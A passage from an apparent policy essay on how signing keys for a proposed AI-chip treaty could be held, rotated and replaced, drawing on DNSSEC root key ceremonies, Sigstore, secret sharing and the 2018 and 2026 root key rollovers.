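The people at a DNSSEC root ceremony never approve changes to the root zone. In February they sign the keys that VeriSign will use from April to June, before anyone knows what the zone will contain by then, so they couldn't veto a country's removal from it, for example. Treaty approvers, by contrast, would be signing the rules themselves.

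### Inside a ceremony

The root key exists in HSMs at two sites, one in El Segundo, California, and the other in Culpeper, Virginia. Each has everything it needs to carry on without the other. At each site, seven volunteers from the internet's technical community serve as Crypto Officers, and three of them have to be there to activate HSM. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) and RIPE NCC (2020), the organisation that allocates internet addresses in Europe, describe who opens what. A ceremony goes roughly like this:

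1. The ceremony administrator, who leads the event, and an internal witness open the safe room together. Neither can do it alone.
2. One safe security controller opens the safe that holds the HSM. A second controller opens another safe, which contains the officers' deposit boxes.
3. The Crypto Officers unlock their boxes with metal keys that they have brought from home. They take out their smart cards and check that nobody has disturbed the numbered, tamper-evident bags.
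4. Staff start a signing computer that has no network connection. IANA publishes the operating system image and its hash.
5. Three officers' cards go into the HSM one after another, which activates the root key.
6. Staff bring in VeriSign's list of public keys on a removable drive and check that it really came from VeriSign. The HSM then signs it.
7. Staff shut down the HSM, seal the equipment and cards in new bags and return them to the safes.

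Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which is published in the policy. The protection comes from keeping the cards in the safe between ceremonies and the metal keys outside it.

The administrator follows a detailed script that IANA publishes beforehand. According to *Root KSK Management in 2020*, a presentation by the head of IANA (Davies, 2020), the team may depart from the script as long as witnesses see the change and somebody records it. Anyone can watch the ceremony live. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) includes the annotated script, the computer logs and footage from three audit cameras for the sixtieth ceremony, held in El Segundo on 11 February 2026. That ceremony was scheduled from 10 am to 3.30 pm, followed by a debriefing. Outside auditors publish their own reports, which IANA's *DNSSEC Information* lists.

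The debriefings lead to small improvements. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the Crypto Officers, mentions a plastic shield that hides the contacts on a memory card.

### Who can use the key and who can restore it

A quorum of three of the seven Crypto Officers can only activate an HSM that already contains the root key. A different group of seven, the Recovery Key Share Holders, would help if the HSMs failed. IANA keeps encrypted backups of the root key at both sites, and any five of the recovery holders can combine their shares to reconstruct the key that decrypts those backups.

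Five recovery holders couldn't do anything with their shares alone, because the encrypted backups stay in the safes. Three Crypto Officers couldn't do much on their own either. Using the key without permission would take at least seven trusted people in four roles: three officers, two safe controllers, an administrator and a witness.

The recovery holders rarely have to do anything. In *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, IANA asks them to prove once a year that they still have their cards, and to bring them to a ceremony every five years for testing or replacement. In an emergency, both groups should be ready to travel within two or three days. If three recovery shares were lost, the remaining four would be useless, and IANA would have to issue new shares while it still had a working HSM.

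IANA estimates that if 5% of its trusted people are dishonest, the chance that the dishonest ones could together misuse the key is less than one in a million. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4%, and the rest of the protection comes from the people who control the room and the safes. The estimate also assumes that people turn dishonest independently, but an employer or a government could give many of them the same order.

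IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 current Crypto Officers from 13 countries, including Chile, Germany, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. Only one is from the United States. China has no Crypto Officer but has had a recovery holder since 2010. A Russian Crypto Officer retired in 2023.

None of the officers represents a government or signs with a key of their own. Each ceremony produces ordinary signatures from a single key in a device that belongs to one operator. Checking a signature doesn't reveal which officers were present, or whether any were. According to the APNIC account, officers never handle the root key, and ICANN staff carry out the signing. The officers witness the procedure and control access to it, so they have much less power than treaty approvers would.

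### The 2008 argument over who should hold the root key

Several organisations could have held the root key together. In October 2008 the US Commerce Department, which had to authorise every change to the root zone, asked for public comments on how to sign it. The notice from the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA's *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name* (2008), offered six models. In the last, called "M of N", two or more organisations each hold a fragment of the root key and have to combine some or all of the fragments to use it (*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*).

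The model reflected VeriSign's proposal of the previous month to share control among the 12 organisations that run the root servers, the machines that distribute the root zone. VeriSign argued that requiring several parties was better than relying on one organisation, which might fail or fall under somebody else's control. Each operator would have a green plastic key and a PIN, and the HSM would sign only after enough operators had used theirs. The operators would meet once a year to sign 12 monthly key lists in advance.

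In VeriSign's version, though, the operators' plastic keys would only identify them to the HSM and wouldn't hold fragments of the root key. The HSM would stay in VeriSign's own building in Mountain View, California. VeriSign said this wouldn't give it any special control.

It suggested an unusually low quorum of one fewer than half the operators, or five of 12. Two separate groups of five could have signed contradictory key lists, and blocking a signature would have taken eight refusals. Only three of the 12 operators were based outside the United States. The Internet Governance Project (2008), an alliance of academics, objected that American operators could sign without support from any other region. Guaranteeing even one foreign signature would have required a quorum of at least ten.

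The group also warned that once the world relied on one root key, leaving the existing system would become much harder. Anyone who broke away could copy the root zone and sign it with a new key, but everyone's software would still check signatures against the old one. Leaving would be even harder for the owner of a treaty chip, who can't install a different public key as a DNS operator can.

Reid, who had worked with the DNS for almost 20 years, thought that four of the six models would work technically (*Response to NTIA NoI on DNSSEC-signing the DNS root*, 2008). Reid considered M of N the best politically because it could prevent any one organisation or country from holding the key. Reid also wanted a backup site under a different legal system, in case export controls or other laws made it impractical to distribute the keys from the first site.

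In the most radical comment, *Enhancing DNS Security*, Wheeler (2008), a private individual, argued that M of N missed the real problem, which was that no single party has everyone's trust. Wheeler wanted every country to sign the root, either separately or with a bloc. Each user's software would then select which countries' signatures to accept, often based on the user's nationality. Wheeler thought countries would be more willing to join if they could leave at any time, and conceded that DNSSEC might need small changes to handle so many signers.

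Separate national signatures also suit a chip treaty best, but the other half of Wheeler's idea would defeat the treaty's purpose. If American chips accepted any ruleset with an American signature and Chinese chips any with a Chinese one, each country would be regulating itself. A country that ignores a change to the root zone mostly affects its own users, whereas one that ignores a cap on training runs gains an advantage over everyone else. The chips therefore have to require other countries' signatures even if their owners object.

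### What the department adopted

The department received 55 comments and chose none of the more ambitious schemes. In June 2009 ICANN (2009) announced an interim arrangement in which it would manage the root key and VeriSign the zone signing key. NTIA, ICANN and VeriSign's *Implementing DNSSEC at the Root* (2009) explains that this stayed close to the existing division of work so that signing could begin quickly without endangering the DNS. Almost all the commenters wanted the root signed. The presentation also lists a point from the comments that DNSSEC was about the integrity of data, not control.

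A quorum survived as a way to control access to ICANN's HSMs. For the first ceremonies in 2010, ICANN selected 21 community representatives. IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* barred anyone affiliated with ICANN, VeriSign or the Commerce Department. The basic arrangement has lasted through one change of root key in 2018 and into another in 2026.

The arrangement worked for the DNS because governments were willing to leave the key with a single operator in the United States. Some disliked this, but the root zone was already under American supervision, and DNSSEC didn't take away anything they had. Rival states would be giving up control of their own chips, so the same compromise is unlikely to satisfy them.

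### What went wrong in 2020

On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony was due, staff in El Segundo tried to open one of the safes to replace its lock. The lock accepted the combination but the bolt didn't move. IANA postponed the ceremony (*Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020) and called in a locksmith, who drilled for about 20 hours over two days. The drilling triggered some of the lock's anti-burglary defences, which made the job harder. On 15 February Davies (2020) announced that the safe was open, and the ceremony went ahead four days late. During the wait, the organisers worried that officers would have to fly home, which could have left them with an open safe and no quorum.

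The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on 23 April, early in the coronavirus pandemic. IANA had spread its officers around the world to make collusion harder, and now they couldn't travel. Murphy (2020) reported in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* that ICANN's board had warned that failing to hold the ceremony could cause widespread outages by July. One last resort was to stop signing the root.

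IANA moved the ceremony to El Segundo and held it on the planned date with only seven staff in the building. Four of the seven officers had sent four ICANN employees in the Los Angeles area the means to access their cards. The officers followed the ceremony by video and could interrupt. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the team signed nine months of key lists instead of three so nobody would have to meet again that year. IANA held back the later signatures and released them three months at a time.

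When Davies first raised the idea of using officers' credentials without the officers present, Myasoedov (2020) replied on a public mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. There is no sign that confidence suffered in that way. The officers had agreed to the plan, the board had approved it, and the public could watch.

But the episode shows how much the quorum depends on the operator's good behaviour. The officers' cards protect well against a dishonest employee, but only weakly against ICANN itself. According to Davies's presentation, the sites were designed so that staff could use the root key in a disaster without the minimum number of officers. One option was to drill open the officers' deposit boxes, which IANA had already done to the boxes of two officers who had resigned.

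Both sites are also in the United States. The officer in the APNIC account worries that the US government could stop foreign officers from reaching them, and suggests a site near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. Davies points out that every extra site costs money and gives attackers another target. If the same number of ceremonies rotated among more sites, each site would stand unused for longer, giving an intruder more time to work unnoticed.

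### Sigstore's five keyholders

The open-source project Sigstore uses an arrangement much closer to a treaty quorum. Each of its five keyholders has a separate signing key on a small hardware device. By default, three of them have to sign a new version of the file that lists the keys users' software should trust, according to Sigstore's documentation. The keyholders come from different companies and academic institutions, according to Sigstore's *Security model*.

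The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) describes the plan for Sigstore's first key ceremony. The five keyholders would create their keys during a live broadcast and publish the public halves in an online repository, where viewers could check them. They would then all sign the first file.

Keyholders don't have to travel for later signings. *EXISTING SIGNER*, the project's instructions for keyholders, tells them to plug the device into their own computer and sign when they receive a message in a chat channel. It also warns against doing this over a remote connection. A pandemic or a jammed safe wouldn't stop such a signing, and no operator could get a missing signature by drilling open a safe.

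The keyholders still depend on shared software, because they follow instructions to build the signing program from the project's own code. If someone tampered with that code, the program could show all five keyholders a harmless file while their devices signed a different one. Colleagues who can all inspect the code and want the project to succeed can reasonably accept this risk. Rival states should each write their own program to display a ruleset and compute its hash. Their officials could then read the hashes to one another before anyone signed.

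### What rival states could copy

A treaty state could run its own version of the root ceremony almost unchanged. It would need two sites, an offline HSM, people in separate roles, numbered bags and a written script. These measures would protect the state's key from its own employees as well as they protect ICANN's key from ICANN staff. Nobody would have to cross a border to take part, and if some officials fell ill, others could take over their cards because everyone involved answers to the same government.

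Public broadcasts and foreign witnesses could help rivals confirm that an HSM signed a particular file on a particular day, but they can't show that the state has no second copy of the key. Davies says the root ceremonies mainly guard against undetected access, since IANA can replace the key once it knows about a theft. That reasoning assumes the operator wants to find out, but a state that has secretly copied its own key has no reason to report it.

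The parties could make copying harder when the key is created. Suppose a state brings 20 identical HSMs and its rivals choose 19 to take apart. If the state has doctored one, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the rivals leave that one intact, and if it has doctored two or more, they will open at least one. The rivals could then watch the remaining HSM generate the key, put a seal on the device and check the seal at later signings. This would only work if the inspectors could recognise a doctored device, and the state might not want foreign officials near the room where it keeps its key.

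Rival states would not accept the emergency measures of 2020. ICANN could relax its own rules because the people affected trusted its reasons, but no state would let another hold its card or drill open its box. If a treaty allowed exceptions to the normal quorum, the parties would have to agree on the conditions in advance and build them into the chips.

Signing nine months ahead was safe for the root because key lists are routine and nobody benefits from using one early. A chip treaty couldn't safely stockpile lifetime extensions, because any state that obtained them could use them to avoid newer rules. Approvers who signed in advance would also give up their chance to refuse.

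The parties could still copy IANA's practice of signing well before its deadlines. According to the practice statement, VeriSign always has at least 33 days of signatures left at each ceremony, so a four-day delay did no harm. If rulesets last three months, the approvers could aim to sign each new one a month before the old one expires. That would leave time to fix a problem such as a broken lock in one capital, which could shut down every AI chip under the treaty if it delayed signing past the expiry date.

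## Replacing keys and changing the signing parties

A treaty on AI chips might have to work for decades. In that time the devices that hold the keys will wear out, someone may lose or steal a key, and states will want to join or leave. The parties therefore need a way to change the keys and the signers. It has to be at least as hard to abuse as an ordinary ruleset update, because whoever controls the list of signers controls every later ruleset.

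### Four kinds of change

| Change | Who has to authorise it | What changes on the chips |
|---|---|---|
| New key shares for the same key | The agencies or countries that hold the shares | Nothing |
| A new key for an existing approver | That approver, with some safeguard against thieves | One public key |
| A new list of approvers | The highest quorum in the treaty | The key table, and usually the number of signatures required |
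| A new quorum rule | The highest quorum in the treaty | The required number, or the program that counts signatures |

In Petrie and Aarne's design, every change in this table except issuing new key shares is an ordinary update. A chip can't distinguish some of these changes, because one public key replaces another whether state A gets a new key or someone else gets A's vote. So if the treaty lets other states replace A's key in an emergency, it also lets them take A's vote.

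A mistake in a new key table could be permanent. If chips under a 4-of-5 treaty installed a table with the wrong keys for two approvers, only three states could still sign, too few to approve a correction. A chip should therefore accept a new table only if the file has a quorum of valid signatures under both the old table and the new one. The Update Framework has this rule for its own list of trusted keys. Under 4-of-5, a table with one wrong key could still pass this check, so every newly listed key should have to sign as well.

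### New shares for an old key

If a government splits its key among three agencies, a patient thief might steal one share this year and another five years later. In proactive secret sharing, the holders periodically replace all their shares without changing the key, so the thief cannot combine the two.

In the earlier example, the private key is 7 and the three shares are 10, 2 and 5, any two of which are enough to sign. All arithmetic is modulo 11. To refresh the shares, each party draws a random line that passes through zero and sends the others their points on it. Suppose the lines are 2x, 5x and 10x. They add up to 17x, or 6x modulo 11, so party 1 adds 6 to its share, party 2 adds 12 and party 3 adds 18.

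| Party | Old share | New share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |

With the same weights as before, the new shares of parties 1 and 3 give 7 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, the same key. A thief who combined party 1's old share with party 3's new one would get 7 × 10 + 5 × 1 = 75, which leaves 9, and could learn nothing about the key from those two shares.

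But the old shares, 10 and 5, still combine to give 7 however often the parties refresh. The method therefore protects the key only if the holders delete their old shares, and nobody can prove that they have. A government can probably rely on its own agencies to do this, but a bloc of countries has less control over its members, especially former ones.

The holders can also pass the key to a new group. Parties 1 and 3 each multiply their original share by their weight, getting 4 and 3 respectively. Each then splits its result among the new holders. If they use the lines 4 + 2x and 3 + 6x, the total is 7 + 8x, and three new holders receive 4, 1 and 9. If they used parabolas instead of lines, signing would require three of the new holders.

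Refreshing the shares doesn't change the key on the chips, so a large enough group of old shareholders can still produce a valid signature. Suppose a bloc of 20 countries needs 11 members to sign, and over the years it removes 11 of them, refreshing the shares each time. If those 11 all kept their shares from before the first removal, they can still sign for the bloc. Raising the quorum from 11 to 14 has the same weakness, since 11 old shares are still enough. The only sure remedy is to put a new key on every chip.

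### How the internet's root key introduces its successor

The DNS root key provides the best large-scale evidence on replacing a key in other people's machines. Resolvers are servers that look up website names for users, and internet providers run many of them. Every resolver that checks DNSSEC signatures needs a copy of the public root key. About 35% of internet users appear to depend on resolvers that make these checks, according to *Rolling the root key* (2026), an article by APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.

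IANA can't log in to those resolvers to install a new key. It relies mainly on a procedure called RFC 5011, in which the old key vouches for the new one:

1. IANA adds the new public key to the root zone's list of keys and signs the list with the old key.
2. A resolver sees the new key in a validly signed list and starts a timer.
3. If the new key is still there after 30 days, the resolver adds it to the keys it trusts. The wait is longer if the resolver may store the list for more than 30 days, so that it always sees at least two signed lists containing the new key.
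4. IANA starts signing with the new key.
5. IANA later marks the old key as revoked, and resolvers stop trusting it.

The 30-day wait prevents anyone who stole the old key from immediately adding a key of their own. The thief would have to stop a resolver from receiving the genuine list for the whole period, because a valid list without the thief's key cancels the timer.

IANA has left far more time than the rule requires. These are the dates for the current root key, KSK-2024, from IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*:

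| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | Staff generate the key at a ceremony |
| 11 January 2025 | IANA publishes it in the root zone |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that follow RFC 5011 begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | It replaces the old key, KSK-2017 |
| 11 January 2027 | IANA plans to revoke the old key |
| 22 March 2027 | IANA plans to remove the old key from the root zone |
| 29 April 2027 | Staff plan to delete the old private key |

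IANA would like to change the key every three years and keep each new key on standby for about two years before its first use. That gives software makers time to distribute it. When IANA announced KSK-2024, it said the standby period would also let it switch keys early in an emergency.

### The first change, and a key that nobody used

The root key was first due to be replaced on 11 October 2017, but ICANN postponed the change because of confusing signals from resolvers, according to its report *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018). Under a new feature, RFC 8145, resolvers reported to the root servers which keys they trusted. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) describes how some resolvers listed keys that IANA had never used for the root. Others seemed to have the new key one day and only the old one the next, perhaps because several resolvers shared an internet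 address.

The organisers used the extra year to contact software developers who had left the new key out of their programs, and operators whose resolvers seemed not to have it. The change went ahead on 11 October 2018. Four days later, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption, with failures far below the level at which ICANN would have considered going back to the old key. Going back was possible because IANA didn't revoke the old key until three months after the switch. Treaty chips should keep a retired key for a similar period, in case the new one doesn't work.

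The next change was due three years later, but the pandemic disrupted the ceremonies. In April 2023 staff generated a new key, KSK-2023, and then abandoned it. Wessels and Arends explain that the manufacturer was ending support for the HSMs that held the key, so it would have lasted longer than its hardware. IANA switched to another company's HSMs and generated KSK-2024 on them.

Nothing broke, because KSK-2023 hadn't yet reached the root zone. But a treaty state could run into the same problem with a key already in use. NIST's rules forbid exporting an LMS or XMSS private key from the device that holds it, so a state that signs with either scheme would have to change the key on every chip when it retires the device. A state should therefore choose hardware that will be supported for longer than the key will be in use, or have the next key ready well before support ends.

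### Why nobody could tell who was ready in 2026

Before the second key change, two ways of measuring readiness gave very different results. In July 2026 Wessels and Arends reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send RFC 8145 signals trusted KSK-2024. That share had grown almost as it did before the first change, with a sharp jump 30 days after the key was published.

APNIC measured users instead of resolvers, and in April fewer than 20% of users behind signature-checking resolvers appeared to be covered. It used tests in online advertisements to make users' browsers look up specially constructed names. Under the RFC 8509 scheme, a resolver answers a query for one of these names only if it trusts a particular key, and for another only if it doesn't. Otherwise it returns an error.

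The weakness is that computers respond to the error by trying another resolver, which answers normally if it doesn't support the scheme. When APNIC added another test name on 20 April, the share of users who seemed to have the new key fell from 17% to 12%, though the resolvers hadn't changed. Another 7% seemed not to have it. For some users, the test names meaning "trusted" and "not trusted" both worked.

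The resolvers' own signals have different flaws. A resolver with millions of users counts the same as one on a single laptop. Signals may pass through other servers, which obscures their origin, and nobody knows how many resolvers send no signal. APNIC concluded that "we just don't know" whether resolvers had learned the new key.

If the 7% figure had been right, the switch would have cut off about 2.5% of all internet users, unless they had another resolver to fall back on. ICANN made the change on 11 October at 14:00 UTC. Four days later it announced that the switch had gone as planned and it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. An outage for 2.5% of the world's users would have been hard to miss, so the advertisement test probably gave far too high a figure.

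The two changes show that "old signs new" works across a huge number of machines with no central control, if the owners have plenty of time and want their machines to keep working. They are weaker evidence about a treaty, because one organisation held both the old and new keys each time, so nobody gained or lost power. The readiness figures were also unreliable, even though hardly anyone had a reason to falsify them.

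### Chips that miss a key change

A resolver that was turned off from December 2024 until after the key change would have only the old key. The root zone now carries signatures only from the new key, so the resolver couldn't catch up through RFC 5011, and somebody would have to install the new key by hand or with a software update. The owner of a treaty chip can't install keys by hand, but the chip can catch up by working through every update it missed, including the one that replaced A's key.

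Suppose a chip leaves the factory in January 2027, sits in a warehouse for six years and then goes to a new owner. With quarterly updates, it has to process 24 files before it can run the current rules, which takes little time or space. The main danger is that the chip still trusts the keys of 2027. Anyone who has four of those five keys can create a different series of updates for it, starting with a false first update, and put current dates on every file. The chip could not detect that the 24 genuine updates exist.

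Old keys can stay in use for years. In July 2026 about 3.5% of the signalling resolvers still trusted the first root key, which IANA had revoked in 2019, up from about 0.5% in March 2025, according to Wessels and Arends. APNIC suggested in a 2026 article that operating system updates might still have contained the key. This does no harm as long as nobody has the private half. IANA destroys its old private keys at a public ceremony, but four treaty states might quietly keep theirs and use them years later on old chips.

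One defence is to make chips reject all updates once they have gone, say, two years without valid rules. The owner would then have to exchange or scrap them. This would waste some hardware, but Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of AI chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one comes out, so a chip that has spent two years in a warehouse has already lost much of its value. If a chip's clock battery died in storage, the chip would have to treat the two years as over. The parties could also keep spare chips in sealed stores and have inspectors watch while the owners updated them.

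Buyers need protection too, since a used chip may already be running a false history. Before paying, a buyer could get a signed report from the chip containing the hash of its key table and compare that hash with the published one. Aarne and Petrie mention that each chip could require a licence from the government of the country where its owner is supposed to use it. If the chip moved to another country, for example through a sale, it would need to accept a different government's licences. Both governments should sign that change, or a smuggler could arrange it with just one of them.

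During a changeover, chips may have to accept both the old and new keys of state A. Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode stores one key for each signer's name, so a programmer might add the new key under a second name, such as A2. A could then sign twice, and in a 4-of-5 treaty it would need only two other states to pass an update. The code should store both keys under the same name, so that signatures from both count as one.

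### A stolen key

If state A's signing key were enough to authorise its own replacement, as under RFC 5011, a thief who stole it could install a new key and lock A out. If the other states had to approve the replacement, they could refuse and leave the stolen key valid.

A separate recovery key avoids both problems. Each state would generate one before the treaty began, keep it apart from its signing key and use it only to replace that key. The factory would store a hash of the public recovery key in every chip, so a quantum computer would have no public key to attack until the state used its recovery key. The message replacing the signing key would also name the state's next recovery key.

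The recovery key has to override the signing key, because a thief with the signing key would otherwise object to the replacement. Anyone who stole the recovery key could therefore take A's vote. But A might use the recovery key only once in ten years, so it can take precautions that would be impractical for a key it uses every quarter. For example, A could split the recovery key among five agencies in different cities and require four of them to act.

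A chip keeps accepting the stolen key until it receives the replacement message. An owner could withhold the message, but only until the current ruleset expired, because the chip would need that message before it could accept the next genuine update. With three-month rulesets, the stolen key would stop working within about three months on all chips except those that had already accepted forged updates.

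During those months, the most dangerous thief would be another approver, because three allied states need only one stolen key to reach a 4-of-5 quorum. So A should keep checking the public log for any signature from its key that its government didn't authorize.

### A lost key

Under 5-of-5, one lost key blocks every update, including the one that would replace it. If each state has a 1% chance per year of permanently losing its key, the chance that at least one of the five does so within ten years is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. Suppose each state also has a recovery key with the same 1% risk, and replaces a lost key by the end of that year. The chance that some state loses both keys in the same year is then about 0.5% over the decade. The real risk is higher, because a fire or an invasion could destroy both at once.

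For that case, the treaty could let the other four states replace A's key after six months' notice, unless A signed an objection with its existing key. A could object if the others were trying to steal its vote, but not if it had really lost its key. A state that only pretended to have lost its key would have to either object, which would reveal the lie, or lose control of its vote.

The objection would also have to reach the chips. An owner who wanted the replacement to succeed could keep the objection from reaching its chips, so the chips should accept a replacement only with proof from the public log that A hadn't objected. This protection would fail if the four states could sign a false log without A. To prevent that, A would have to be a required signer of the log, and it would need yet another key that it hadn't lost.

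### Members who join or leave

When a state joins or leaves, the parties have to decide whether to change the number of signatures required. The table starts with a 4-of-5 treaty and again assumes that each approver independently agrees 90% of the time.

| Change | New rule | Refusals that block an update | Chance that an update passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4-of-5 | 2 | 91.9% |
| One joins, same number of signatures | 4-of-6 | 3 | 98.4% |
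| One joins, one more signature | 5-of-6 | 2 | 88.6% |
| One leaves, same number of signatures | 4-of-4 | 1 | 65.6% |
| One leaves, one fewer signature | 3-of-4 | 2 | 94.8% |

If a 4-of-5 rule still requires only four signatures after a sixth member joins, two states can no longer block an update together. A group of four could bring in two friendly governments this way, changing the rule to 4-of-6 and then 4-of-7, and the fifth original member would then need three others to help it block anything. Admitting a member should therefore require the highest quorum in the treaty, and the update that adds the new key should also set the new number of required signatures, so that nobody can sign one change without the other.

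A state that leaves the treaty should be able to give up its vote without the other members' permission. If it just stopped signing, a treaty that requires all five members' signatures (5-of-5) could not approve anything further. The state could instead sign a resignation that deletes its key and changes the requirement to 4-of-4. The chips should also require the state's recovery key, so that someone who stole its signing key could not resign on its behalf.

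However, the treaty's rules would still apply to A's chips, and A would no longer have a say in them. Rather than resign on those terms, a government would stay, use its vote and build chips without the restrictions. Aarne and Petrie point out that no state could make frontier AI chips alone in 2025, and that the parties might deliberately keep supply chains divided so that none could. That would hold the treaty together, but it might also deter states from joining.

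The alternative is to release A's chips after a notice period. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice. The other states would need to release their chips on the same date as A, or A would be the only unrestricted state. All the states should agree to this joint release when they sign the chip treaty and build it into the chips, because A might not trust the others to sign its release later, and they might not trust A to sign theirs.

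### A state that splits or changes government

Ordinary elections cause no trouble if the key belongs to an office rather than a person. But after a coup, whoever holds the HSM and enough of the cards controls the country's vote, because chips check only the key and not the legitimacy of the government using it.

The UN has dealt with such cases by deciding whose delegates to seat. In 1971 the General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing instead of the one in Taipei, and in 1991 Russia took over the Soviet Union's seat. If China's vote had depended on a signing key, officials in Taipei might have kept voting for China as long as they had the device that held the key. Under a 5-of-5 rule, they could also have blocked the replacement of their key by refusing to sign the update.

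If a country splits, the parties must also decide how many votes there should be. Suppose a country has divided its key among three agencies, any two of which can sign, and then breaks into two states. If two of the agencies are in the east, the eastern state gets the whole vote, even if most of the chips are in the west. Giving each successor a vote turns five approvers into six, with the consequences shown in the table above. Giving them one joint key would let either successor block everything if both had to sign.

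A state could prepare for a split by naming its successor in its constitution and keeping the recovery key in the capital, but a civil war might leave the wrong side in control of the capital. The other approvers could settle the matter only if the treaty let them replace a key without its holder's consent, which a unanimity rule prevents. A treaty with vetoes may therefore have to either let a government that no longer governs anything keep its veto, or let members replace each other's keys without consent, a power they would fear in ordinary times.

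### Whether the others should be able to remove an approver

Suppose every update needs signatures from all five states, but any four can remove the fifth for misconduct. If state A refuses to sign version 9, the other four can remove A, which changes the signing rule to 4-of-4, and then pass version 9 themselves. The removal rule therefore lets any four states override the veto that the five-signature requirement appears to give each state.

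The same is true of any power to change the list of approvers or the quorum. If ordinary updates need m signatures but r states can rewrite the signing rules, then r states can pass any update, even if r is smaller than m. States can also remove members one after another. If everyone except the target has to agree, four states can remove the fifth, three of the remaining four can remove another, two can then remove a third, and either of the last two can remove the other.

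Letting states remove another party gives them no new power if removal requires as many signatures as the treaty's most demanding decision. In a 4-of-5 treaty without vetoes, four states can already impose any ruleset on the fifth, so letting them remove it changes little at first. The parties would still have to require a larger share of signatures as the group shrank, or three of the remaining four could remove another. In a 5-of-5 treaty, this rule means a state has to agree to its own removal.

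There is still a good argument for a power to remove a signing state. A state that has secretly freed its chips from the rules can refuse every repair, while the others remain bound. Misconduct clauses don't help much, because a chip can't evaluate evidence. It can only check whether enough states have signed an accusation of cheating, and those states may be lying.

A more promising option is to make removal release A's chips as well as cancel its vote. The four could then set their own rules without A, and lift their own restrictions if A had already escaped, but they couldn't use removal to impose rules on A. A single file would have to cancel the vote and release the chips on the same date, or the four might sign only the part they liked. Each chip would also need a reliable record of which state it belonged to, and the parties would have to freeze transfers beforehand, since any chip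 moved to A before the removal took effect would be released too.

This would protect A's control over its own chips, but A would lose its veto over everyone else's. A would also be free to do whatever the rules had forbidden, which would give a state that wanted to escape the treaty a reason to provoke its own removal. A notice period would give the other four time to prepare, roughly as much as they would get if A withdrew. States that joined only because they had a veto would probably not accept a stronger removal power than this.
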